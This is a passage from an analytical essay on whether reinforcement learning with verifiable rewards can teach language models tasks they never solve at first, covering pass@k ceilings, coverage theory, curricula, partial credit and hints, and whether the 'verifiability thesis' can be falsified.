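Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that the pass@k of the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, sets an upper limit on what current training methods can achieve. They compared base and trained models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark,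 a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

Training can have this effect when it concentrates on what already works. Suppose a model solves one problem with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.001. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

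In mathematics, a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number, so the base models' successes after many attempts could be lucky guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning.

Bansal and colleagues' results point the other way. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to a checkpoint, pass@32 rose along with pass@1. It fell only when the model had first trained on written solutions, so they attribute the narrowing to that earlier stage. This explanation fits Yue and colleagues' mathematics runs poorly, because those also began directly from pre-trained models. The number of attempts may explain more of the conflict. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while many of the base models in the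 other study overtook the trained ones only with more attempts. Bansal and colleagues' model was also small and weak at the start, which left more room to improve.

In any case, a ceiling of this kind depends on *k*. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. They sampled up to 1,024 attempts per problem in most tests, but a training run may make hundreds of thousands across many problems. A skill that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 10% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts at one problem, yet it would succeed about 35 times in a run of 350,000. If those successes strengthen a shared skill, as they did in the puzzle world, training can go beyond the apparent ceiling. (Models have also learned problems that they never solved in initial sampling, when designers gave them finer-grained rewards.)

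### Few checks, many samples

The need for a good starting model also has a mathematical basis. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count separately how often a learning method calls the check and how often it draws an answer from the model. They relate both counts to coverage, which is how much probability the base model already gives to good answers.

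The coverage coefficient compares the base model with an ideal trained model, which earns the most reward after a penalty for moving away from the base model. Each answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the ideal model gives it divided by the probability that the base model gives it. The coefficient, *C*, is the largest of these ratios. If the ideal model gives some answer a probability of 0.8 and the base model gives it 1 in 10,000, then *C* is at least 8,000. *C* is roughly the number of answers a learner has to draw from the base model before it finds a good one by chance.

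Let β be the strength of the penalty, and let the best and worst rewards differ by 1. The theorem covers models that score each answer by a weighted sum of *d* features. When *d* is at least 1/β<sup>3</sup>, any method that works on all such tasks must either check at least an eighth of all possible answers or draw at least on the order of

min{*C*, e<sup>1/(2β)</sup>}

samples from the model. The second term is there because the penalty itself limits how far the ideal model can move from the base model.

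The proof uses a problem with one good answer hidden among many. The learner must either search blindly through settings of the model until one makes that answer likely, which takes exponentially many tries in *d*, or draw about *C* answers from the base model until the right one appears.

The number of calls to the check can be far smaller than the number of samples. Foster and colleagues describe a method, SpannerSampling, that draws many pairs of answers but has a pair marked only when its two answers differ in ways that earlier marks don't cover. The number of marks it needs grows with *d*<sup>2</sup> and doesn't depend on *C*, while the number of samples grows in proportion to *C*. This matters when marking is slow or expensive, as when people do it or a proof checker runs for hours.

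For the verifiability thesis, the result means that making checks faster or easier doesn't reduce the work of generating answers. Even with a perfect, effortless check, the number of answers a learner has to generate depends on the base model. The theorem concerns the hardest tasks of a certain kind and methods that can use a model only by drawing samples from it, and it doesn't show that any particular mathematics problem is hard.

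Exploring step by step may help. On the 50-step lock, random guessing has only a 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> chance of getting the whole sequence right, but a 1 in 2 chance of getting each action right. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner that explores within an answer can rely on coverage of single steps instead of whole answers, under the extra assumption that the same simple kind of model can represent the ideal choices one step at a time.

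The theorem explains why the starting probability matters, but it doesn't provide a way to measure it, because *C* is defined in terms of the ideal trained model, which nobody has before training.

### Estimating rates too small to sample

Rare failures of language models pose a similar measurement problem. A harmful output that appears once in a million replies may not show up in testing but will appear often in a product with millions of users. Researchers have developed ways to estimate such rates without waiting for a failure, and some of these might also work for rare successes.

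In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared two approaches on small models. Importance sampling changes how inputs are sampled to make the rare output more common, then corrects for the change by reweighting. For example, an input made 1,000 times more likely than normal counts for only a thousandth each time it comes up. The other approach fits a smooth probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extends it to the rare output. Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both did better than plain sampling.

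In that work, the randomness came from the inputs, since the model always gave its most likely output. Reachability concerns repeated attempts at one fixed problem, so the method would need some adaptation. The method also requires a way to make success more common, and there may be no known way to do that for an unsolved problem.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead extrapolates from the probability that each of a set of test queries produces a certain behaviour. It fits an extreme-value distribution, the kind that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, to the highest of these probabilities, and uses it to predict how high the probability will go among many more queries. A developer might apply the same method to successes to predict whether a set of a million problems is likely to contain a few that the model can already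 solve sometimes. But the forecast assumes that rare cases follow the same pattern as common ones, and the paper leaves tests of that fit and estimates of uncertainty to later work.

Another standard technique for rare events breaks the event into stages. Suppose that a proof has six steps and a model gets from each step to the next 10% of the time. Plain sampling would take a million attempts on average to produce one complete proof. If the experimenter saves the attempts that reach each step and makes 100 new attempts from there, 600 partial attempts are enough to estimate the success rate, probably to within a factor of two or so. This suits language models, which can continue from any saved text. But the experimenter needs a way to recognise the intermediate steps, and a check that marks only the final answer doesn't provide one. The technique doesn't help with the padlock, which has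 no visible stages.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies more methods from statistical physics to the problem and describes their use on language models as still at an early stage. These methods are designed to find rare behaviour in a finished model, so using them to predict whether training will succeed would go beyond their original purpose.

### When successes aren't enough

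Even an exact success rate might not predict learning. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) looked at mathematics problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before reinforcement learning. They called a problem unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time at the end. To reduce the effect of luck, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learned or unlearnable only if all three runs gave that result. The table gives shares of the initially hard problems. The rows don't add up to 100% because some problems fell into different categories in different runs.

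| Model | Learned | Unlearnable despite successes | No success during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 26% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14% | 17% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 32% | 22% | 38% |

Too few successes seemed the likely reason that some problems were unlearnable, so Chen and colleagues stored correct attempts and reused them so that every group of eight contained exactly one. This slowed learning on the learnable problems and didn't make the others learnable. Using groups of 64 attempts on the unlearnable problems alone didn't help much either. Training the smallest model directly on a larger model's correct answers also didn't help much with these problems, although it worked on the learnable ones.

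They then compared how training on correct answers to different problems would change the model's parameters. For easy problems, these changes pointed in similar directions, so progress on one would help with the others. The changes for unlearnable problems had little in common with those for any other problem, including near copies. For example, one problem is to find the positive integer *x* that satisfies *x*(*x* + 1)(*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) + 1 = 379<sup>2</sup>. Even new versions that differed in little except the number on the right led to rather different parameter changes. In the puzzle world, by contrast, a win on any rule seemed to strengthen a skill that all the rules shared. A count of successful groups probably predicts learning only when success on one problem helps with others.

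Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning. In one case the model had to find the volume of a region in space. It described the region as a square, worked out a wrong area of 256, multiplied it by 1/8 for no good reason, and got the correct answer, 32. Reinforcing that attempt doesn't teach the model much about volumes.

A defender of Wei's law can blame the check. A check that rewards nonsense ending in the right number fails Wei's low-noise requirement, and a check of the whole argument would have rejected it. This is a fair reply for the flawed solutions, but it explains the other failures less well, unless the larger model's correct answers were also full of bad reasoning. That is possible, because Chen and colleagues had filtered those answers only for correctness.

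"Unlearnable" is also a strong word for what they measured. The models had at most three billion parameters, and training ended when performance on other problems stopped improving. With longer training, success on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on other problems fell, which suggests that the model was memorising the unlearnable ones. More pre-training on suitable text might help. In two models trained on an extra 20 billion tokens, parameter changes were more similar across hard problems, but Chen and colleagues didn't test whether those models went on to learn the problems.

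Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) show in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* how, in theory, a model can succeed often and still not learn. In their simplified model of reasoning, the learner chooses one of its existing skills at each step, and only the final answer is graded. For each choice, they divide the chance of success when the learner makes it by the chance when it doesn't. Training makes the choice more likely if this ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the right choice at every step has a ratio above 1 by some fixed margin, the number of training steps needed grows only with the square of the solution's length.

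Parity problems lack such a margin. The input is a row of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at certain hidden positions. A learner that picks positions at random gets the right answer about half of the time, because any wrong selection agrees with the right one on half of all inputs. But choosing one position correctly helps only if all the other choices are right as well. The ratio exceeds 1 by just 1/2<sup>d−1</sup>, which for 50 numbers is about 2 in a million billion. Successes are plentiful, yet learning from them takes exponentially long. (A learner that treated each mark as an equation could find the hidden positions from little more than 50 marks, so the search method matters here too.)

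A smaller example shows why a success rate can be a poor predictor. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each a 1 or a 2. Writing 1, 1 always passes, writing 2, 2 passes only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never pass. If the model writes each digit as a 1 with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, an answer whose first digit is 1 passes with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>, and an answer whose first digit is 2 passes with probability (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/2. The first probability is larger only when *p*<sub>0</sub> is above 1/3. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model that starts above 1/3 learns to pass every time, while one that starts below 1/3 ends up writing 2, 2 and passing half of the time.

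A model with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.3 passes 33.5% of its attempts before training, and one with *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.4 passes 34%, but the first ends at 50% and the second at 100%. With ten attempts per prompt, the initial gap is wider, at 81% against 91%, but it still doesn't show that training will push the two models in opposite directions. A developer could predict this by sorting a sample of attempts by their first digit. The weaker model passes 30% of attempts that begin with 1 and 35% of those that begin with 2, so training will push it the wrong way. The steps in a language model's reasoning aren't so clearly labeled, and Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure the ratio there.

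## Whether a first success can be supplied by design

When a model never solves a task, its developer can add easier versions of the task to training, give partial credit to failed attempts, or show the model part of a solution. If one of these remedies always worked and required few resources, reachability would hardly limit the verifiability thesis, because anyone with a good check could also arrange a first success.

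### Easier versions of one puzzle

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a puzzle about a star-shaped network, in which several branches run outwards from a central point. The model reads a list of the links between points and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The check compares its answer with the true path. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved the hard version, in which the star has ten branches and each path has ten points.

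Four training methods left the success rate at zero. One was plain GRPO, which had only groups of failed attempts to learn from. Another, VinePPO, is meant to score individual steps of an attempt by having the model continue several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then comparing the success rates. If no continuation succeeds, both rates are zero and so is the step's score. Best-of-N training rewards the model for at least one success in a set of attempts, which should encourage variety, but the extra variety didn't produce a success either. These methods use the results of the check in different ways but add no information to them.

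The fourth method, Progress Rewards, adds a helper, a second model that finishes the attempts. Prakash and Buvanesh tried helpers that could solve the hard version about 65% or 85% of the time. With these helpers, 50% to 60% of the steps received a nonzero score. The model being trained still solved nothing, and its answers often broke down into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers worked too differently from the model for their successes to guide it.

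All four methods worked on a small star with three branches and paths of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. Prakash and Buvanesh went back to the plain method and solved the hard version by mixing easier stars into the training problems in equal proportion.

| Easier stars mixed in | What the model learned to do | Hard version solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches, paths of five points | Probably to follow a branch to its end, go back and try the next | Yes |
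| Two branches, paths of five points | Look at two branches, then answer | No |
| Five branches, paths of two points | Look the answer up directly in the list | No |
| All three kinds | Solve every kind in the mixture | Yes |

In the two failures, the average score levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. An easier problem helps only if the simplest way to solve it is also part of solving the hard one. With two branches, the model never has to search systematically, and with paths of two points it never has to go back. The last row shows that designers don't need to know which easier version is the right one, as long as it is among those they include.

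The hard version was also closer to solvable than one would expect from its zero success rate. One of the helpers had trained only on stars with five branches, yet it solved about 65% of the stars with ten. A single procedure solves stars of every size, and a program can generate as many as the designer wants. A family of staged combination locks is harder to obtain, because each lock contains part of a secret. Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one puzzle and leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or programming.

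### Easy problems that get in the way

In mathematics, *POPE* (Qu, Setlur et al., 2026) found the opposite. After training only on 256 problems that it had failed in all of 128 attempts, a model with four billion parameters solved 13.6% of them at the first attempt. Adding 256 easier problems to the training set, which the model could already solve about 30% of the time, reduced the share of hard problems solved to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 reduced it to 2.2%.

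Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of training to keep improving what already earns rewards in ways that hold back everything else. The easy problems dominate the early steps, and the changes they cause can make success on the hard ones less likely. A smaller experiment paired a hard problem with one of two easy problems. The unrelated easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one, while the closely related one slowed it much less, although both easy problems were about equally difficult for the model at the start.

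Relatedness probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. All the stars need the same procedure, while two competition problems may share nothing except that both are mathematics. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference clearly with programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The puzzles use a programming language that Sun and colleagues invented, so solutions could not have appeared in any model's pre-training data.

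Sun and colleagues' target was a family of puzzles in which the factory must accept tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. They first trained a model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Training on puzzles about matching colour patterns led to near-complete mastery of the target. When the intermediate puzzles instead treated colours as binary digits and compared numbers, the model stayed stuck at a low success rate on the target. A designer could not have chosen the better family by difficulty alone. They add that a suitable family isn't always available.

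### Partial credit for failed programs

Sun and colleagues also reached the same target without any intermediate family. Before training, their model, again with four billion parameters, had a pass@128 of 0% on the 100 test puzzles. If that means all 12,800 attempts failed, the rule of three puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,300. Training with a binary reward for passing every test made no progress.

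A program that fails some of its tests may pass others, so they next rewarded the share of tests passed. The average score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched back to the binary reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped to nearly 100%. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for sudden learning after a long period without visible progress. They saw similar jumps with a larger model and on other programming tasks.

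Partial credit probably stalled because it also rewards incorrect programs that pass most of the tests. A factory that accepts every tape containing green, green, red will pass most tests for the longer sequence. Suppose that in a group of 16 attempts, one program passes every test, seven near misses pass 90% of them, and eight pass half, for a mean score of 0.71. The correct program scores 0.29 above the mean and each near miss scores 0.19 above it, so the seven near misses together receive 82% of the reinforcement. With a binary reward, the correct program would receive all of it.

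But the binary reward can't help until a correct program appears. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, so 450 steps amount to about 346,000 attempts. Even at a success rate of 0.01%, about 35 of these would be correct programs. Training in the puzzle world of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues had even odds at about that number of successful groups, though the match may be a coincidence. The warm-up seems to have raised the success rate from almost zero to a level where the binary reward could take over, even though the training curve still looked flat.

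Sun and colleagues also made the jump come sooner by saving correct programs and reusing them in later groups, but training then took longer to settle. Showing the model which tests it had failed also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable. On a harder family of puzzles, the warm-up failed. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

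### When failures are too far from the goal

Partial credit can rank failed attempts only if they differ in something it measures. An informal experiment from 2026 gave twelve language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three attempts each at reproducing a published experiment on debate between AI systems. In the published experiment, a small neural network judges which digit an image shows after seeing only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both choose their moves by searching ahead.

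The experimenter listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met. Judged pass or fail, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed and all three by GPT-5.6 passed, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. o1 produced the first working search and debate in one of its three attempts. Later models wrote programs that looked right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar cooperate with the honest player.

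The experimenter also argues that the list would have been of little use for training the earliest models. Their programs were so far from correct that checking them would have shown almost no difference between them, and in 2023 the task would have looked impossible to verify. Once models produced partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. This suggests that how verifiable a task appears depends partly on who attempts it.

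That observation is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from 36 attempts at one task, scored against a list whose author knew what a correct program looked like, and nobody trained a model on the scores. The two claims are also slightly in tension. If the list could already show progress from GPT-3.5 onwards, it might have provided a useful training signal, though perhaps not one fine enough to distinguish between several attempts by the same model.

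### Whether a finer check is more verifiability

Defenders of the thesis can argue that the success of partial credit supports it. Continuous reward is the fifth of Wei's properties, and a score for each test comes closer to it than a single pass or fail. Sun and colleagues improved the check, and the model learned a task it couldn't learn before, as Wei's law predicts. On this reading, reachability isn't a separate condition, because a task with no first success within reach has a check that is too coarse.

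The reply works for some tasks but is hard to extend to all of them. Sun and colleagues used the same kind of check on the harder family, where it scored each test just as precisely, and training failed. In the star puzzle, the helpers gave graded scores for individual steps, and the model learned nothing from them. A defender could answer that these scores were misleading, since a continuous reward is supposed to rank solutions by their real quality. But whether a score leads a learner towards success depends on the attempts the learner makes, so a definition of verifiability that includes this still includes reachability.

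Someone also has to create the finer check. In Manufactoria this takes almost no effort, because an ordinary program can compute which tapes a factory should accept. In the debate experiment, someone who understood the finished program had to write the 14 requirements. For a mathematical proof, a list of intermediate steps may be most of the proof.

### Starting near the end

When somebody has already solved the task, a designer can start the learner close to success and gradually move the starting point back. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game and started the program's attempts near the end of the recording. As the program improved, they moved the starting point towards the beginning.

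On the 50-step lock with two actions, a learner that works backwards in this way needs about two attempts per step, or 100 in all.

The order of starting points matters. A method from 2016 started attempts at random points in a recording, but Salimans and Chen found that the program benefited from the recording only if the starting point moved gradually backwards. On Montezuma's Revenge, it was also crucial to adjust the starting point to the program's progress instead of following a fixed timetable. *Backplay* (2018) describes a similar method that uses a fixed timetable. This method needs only the situations in the recording, not the player's actions, so the program can find its own way from each situation and may end up better than the recorded player.

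### Hints from a written solution

A language model can start partway through a task if it is given the opening of a written solution. For each of their hard problems, Qu and colleagues cut off a human-written solution at several evenly spaced points and chose the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening less than a quarter as long as the solution. Half of the training problems came with the opening as a hint and an instruction to build on it, and the other half were the same problems without the hint.

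The table gives the share of the hard problems that the trained model solved without hints in at least one of 16 attempts. Before training, the share was 7.4%.

| Training problems | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard and 256 easier | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard and about 1,000 easier | 25.1% | 36.4% |

Hints helped in every case, and they helped most where easier problems would otherwise have interfered. But the first row also shows how much plain training achieved on problems chosen for having no success in 128 attempts. In a fresh test before training, the model solved 0.57% of them at the first attempt. At that rate, about one in 22 groups of eight attempts contains a success, so the model could already solve many of these problems, though rarely.

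Training the model to imitate the full human solutions worked far worse than using them as hints. After this training, the model solved only 12.4% of the hard problems in 16 attempts. Humans write solutions in a style that isn't natural to the model, and Qu and colleagues argue that imitating them disrupts the model's own way of reasoning.

Qu and colleagues think that what the model learns with a hint carries over to problems without one because models often go back over earlier steps while they reason. A model that starts from a hint therefore also practises on positions it could have reached alone. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase any of the hint. It then solved more problems with hints and fewer without them, which supports their explanation.

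### Credit for hinted successes

Training with hints can also teach a model to depend on them. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by comparing how likely the model is to write an answer with the hint and without it. A successful answer gets little credit if the hint made it much more likely.

Let *p* be the model's success rate without the hint and *q* its success rate with it. The correction multiplies the credit for a success by *p*/*q* on average, and the penalty for a failure by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). If a hint raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 40%, each hinted success receives on average 1/400 of the normal credit, and each hinted failure receives about 1.7 times the normal penalty.

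In its exact form, this correction can't make an impossible problem learnable. It makes the average training step equal to the step that plain training would take with unlimited attempts, which is proportional to *p*. Hints replace rare large steps with many small ones, which reduces the role of luck, but the average step is still zero when *p* = 0. The version that Agrawal and colleagues use in practice limits the weights and applies them to one piece of text at a time, so it may not follow this rule exactly.

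They trained a model with seven billion parameters on 595 competition problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. The hints ranged from the first fifth of a reference solution to the whole of it. On three other sets of mathematics problems, the model then averaged 31.7% at the first attempt, compared with 27.8% after plain GRPO and 30.3% after their own version of Qu and colleagues' method.

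The gains on the 595 training problems were modest. With 16 attempts and no hints, the model solved 4.7% of them before training, 7.0% after plain GRPO and 14.8% after training with corrected hints. The designers had a full solution to every problem, but the model still failed most of them. A smaller model solved only 1.3% of the training problems at the first attempt after training with the corrected method, compared with 6.1% after the uncorrected one, although the corrected method did slightly better on the other sets. The lower training score would be expected if the correction gives less weight to successes the model could hardly have produced alone, but Agrawal and colleagues ran the smaller model only once per method.

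### Hints that come and go

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a hint only after it has tried a problem unaided and every attempt has failed. The hint, shown in the next round, is the first part of the reference solution. It grows by one part after each further round of failures and shrinks by one part after a round with any success. The model learns from a hinted answer only if that answer scores higher than every unaided attempt at the same problem, and it learns to give the answer without the hint.

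The method was tested in a simulation where solving a hard problem required four difficult decisions. These decisions came in eight types, and the reference solutions were deliberately wrong about three. The table gives the success rates on new hard problems without hints.

| Training method | Success on hard problems |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.0% |
| Training that included imitating the reference solutions | 12.8% |
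| Full solution always visible | 1%, the same as guessing |
| Hints after failure, with only improved answers kept | 99.5% |

The model that always saw the full solution learned to copy the final answer. Imitation taught the model the errors along with the correct decisions. If each decision has an independent 3-in-8 chance of being one of the faulty types, only about 15% of problems contain none of the three faulty types, which is close to the 12.8% that imitation achieved. The successful method accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted answers per run, which was enough because the same decisions came up in many problems.

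Phan and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model with two possible responses, that plain training takes time at least proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the starting success rate. Their hint-based method takes time at most proportional to log(1/*p*), because each accepted answer multiplies the chance of giving that answer again. If each one doubled that chance, twenty would raise it from one in a million to near certainty. The proof depends on somebody being able to supply a hint strong enough to succeed with some fixed probability, however small *p* is.

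With a language model of three billion parameters, the method averaged 26.8% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 19.7% for plain GRPO and 21.8% for the best rival method. It also raised the average on three tests of general knowledge and science from 28.3% to 32.2%.

### What is left for an unsolved problem

The remedies differ in what the designer has to bring, and some of it doesn't exist for a problem that nobody has solved.

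| Remedy | What the designer has to supply | Available for an unsolved problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Related tasks, some of which the model can already solve | Often, but it may be unclear which tasks are related |
| Partial credit | A check that ranks failures | If progress can be measured without knowing the solution |
| Hints | At least the opening of a working solution | Only as a guess |
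| Starting near the end | Situations known to lead to success | If the end is known and one can work back from it |

Some problems give a designer more ways to supply a first success than others. The hexagon problem that AlphaEvolve worked on offers partial credit from the start. A Rubik's cube has a known solved state, so a designer can create easy starting positions by turning a solved cube once, then twice. Conjectures like those in the Erdős set have neither advantage. Lean can confirm that a proof is complete, but counting the steps proved so far doesn't show whether they will lead to a complete proof.

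For such a conjecture, the designer can still collect special cases, weaker versions and theorems from the same field, but it is hard to choose among them. In Manufactoria, the solutions were known, so it was possible to explain why pattern matching helped and binary numbers didn't. Including everything worked for the stars, but unrelated problems slowed learning in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

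Guesses may be useful even when they are partly wrong. In Phan and colleagues' simulation, the reference solutions contained systematic errors, and training succeeded because the check rejected the answers that relied on them. A mathematician's outline of a proof could help in the same way, since a wrong outline would only waste some attempts. A reliable check makes it safe to use unreliable hints, which counts in favour of the verifiability thesis. But the hints in the simulation were right about five of the eight decisions, and nobody knows how often an outline for an open conjecture is right about the step that matters.

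Defenders also answer that the designer doesn't need a first success on the unsolved problem. Many solved problems have written solutions, and a model that trains on them may become able to solve new ones. The gains on problems outside the training sets support this, as do the Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled without practising on them. Qu and colleagues describe a limit, however. The model lacks the knowledge needed for some problems, and they expect that even showing it the opening of a correct solution may not help with those.

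## Whether the amended claim still predicts anything

Adding a condition to the verifiability thesis protects it from counterexamples such as the twenty-wheel lock. It could also protect the thesis from every possible counterexample, and then the thesis would tell a forecaster nothing. The risk depends on the wording, and five wordings are worth comparing:

1. Wei's original: AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.
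2. The search version: AI will learn every verifiable task on which it can reach a success by searching from its current priors.
3. The threshold version: a named model with a named budget will learn a verifiable task if its expected number of successes is above a stated threshold.
4. The design version: AI will learn every task that has a check that ranks failures, or for which designers can supply easier versions.
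5. The comparative version: if a model starts with the same success rate on two tasks, it will learn the more verifiable one sooner.

| Version | What would refute it | Can anyone know its terms in advance? | What verifiability still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A solvable, checkable task that AI never solves | Often not, because the usual proof that a task is possible is that someone has solved it | Makes the whole prediction |
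| Search | A checkable task that AI fails to learn although a success was within reach | Only if someone estimates reach before training | Separates tasks that can be learned from marks from the rest |
| Threshold | Training runs that fail far more often than their expected successes imply | Yes, if successes are common enough to sample | Supplies the marks, but doesn't rank tasks that all have good checks |
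| Design | A task with a ranking check or easier versions that AI still fails to learn | Partly, since it is hard to foresee whether the ranking or the easier tasks will help | Guides the learner before its first success |
| Comparative | Many matched pairs in which AI learns the less verifiable task first | Yes, if judges score the tasks before training | Accounts for the whole difference within a pair |

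### When "reachable" means "reached"

The search version is the most open to the objection that it predicts nothing. Suppose a model makes a million attempts at a checkable task and learns nothing. A defender can say that no success was within reach. If a new model learns the task from the same check a year later, the defender can say that a success is now within reach. If the only evidence of reachability is what happened in training, this explanation fits any result. The search version then amounts to saying that AI learns the checkable tasks it learns, which would be true even if AI never learned anything.

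Another problem is that Wei's original claim sets no deadline. However long a task stays unsolved, AI might still solve it next year, so no finite record can refute the claim. His separate forecast about problems with all five properties does have a deadline, "the next few years" from July 2025, but it too covers only "solvable" problems.

Part of the amended claim is a mathematical fact. If attempts are independent and each has the same nonzero chance of success, a first success will eventually come. The amended claim is testable only if it adds something to this, such as an advance estimate of that chance or a prediction that successes will lead to learning.

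### Survival of the fittest

Evolutionary biology has faced the same charge for more than a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, Herbert Spencer introduced the idea of the survival of the fittest in 1864. Critics objected that if biologists define the fittest organisms as those that leave the most offspring, the principle means only that organisms with more offspring have more offspring. Some biologists did define fitness this way. In 1968, C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

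Susan Mills and John Beatty replied in 1979 that fitness is a disposition. An animal can be fit even if it dies in an accident before it breeds, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody drops it. On this account, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring. The fitter one can still leave fewer, so the principle is no longer true by definition.

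A model's chance of success is a disposition in the same sense. A success can be reachable for a model even if the model happens to fail every time it tries, so "reachable" and "reached" mean different things.

*Fitness as a function* objects to this reply because a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves. Likewise, a high success rate doesn't explain why a model succeeds. But a forecaster doesn't need that explanation if she can measure the disposition before the event. A chemist can tell from sugar's structure that it will dissolve, without putting any in water. Developers can rarely infer a model's success rate from its internal workings, but they can often sample some attempts before training.

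The threshold version predicts that a model that passes once in 1,000 attempts before training will pass most of the time afterwards. This can turn out false, as it did for the problems that Chen and colleagues called unlearnable, so using earlier successes to predict later success isn't circular.

Mills and Beatty's definition later ran into a different problem. Suppose one kind of organism leaves two offspring every year and then dies, while another leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but over two years the first population grows fourfold and the second only threefold. The philosopher Robert Brandon therefore subtracted from the average a term for the variation in offspring numbers, and conceded that the term's form depends on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the list of such corrections is probably endless, because every reproductive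 strategy provokes a counter-strategy. If so, the single definition would become a collection of separate measurements.

The threshold version could also end up predicting nothing, because the number of successful groups a run needs depends on the training recipe. If researchers had to fit a new threshold to the results of every recipe, they would only be describing those results. The threshold is useful to the extent that it holds for recipes they haven't tried.

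Still, having a number is an advantage. *Tautology 5a the issues* argues that the principle of natural selection seems bound to be a tautology while the argument stays verbal, but yields predictions once someone puts in figures, because a smaller difference in fitness implies a different outcome. Similarly, "AI will learn what is within reach" rules nothing out, while "this run has a 50% chance of learning the task" is a forecast someone can score over many runs.

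### Unseen planets

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory has to rule out some observations. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he accepted an added assumption only if it made the theory easier to test. Reachability fails this requirement if it only narrows the claim, because a law about checkable tasks within reach rules out less than a law about all checkable tasks.

To pass Popper's test, the amended claim has to rule out something the original claim allowed. The threshold version can do this if it also implies that a model with far too few expected successes will not learn the task from its marks. The count of expected successes then has to include successes on related tasks, because those can teach the same skill.

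Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, thought that scientists may reasonably protect a theory from apparent refutations for years if their amendments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

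Le Verrier twice amended the account of the solar system by proposing an unseen planet, and both times he told astronomers where to look. Calling a task unreachable only after a model has failed at it is like proposing a planet without giving its position. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did make a testable prediction. Their count implied how many of the longer runs would learn the rare switch, and the results matched. Wei's five properties give no such number, because the check hadn't changed. The successful prediction makes the amendment progress by Lakatos's standard, although the evidence comes from a single small puzzle world.

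### How long "current" lasts

The search version refers to "current" priors, which differ with every new model, so the set of tasks it covers changes too. A developer can estimate success rates for the next training run by sampling from the model they have, but forecasting the next decade requires the success rates of models that nobody has built.

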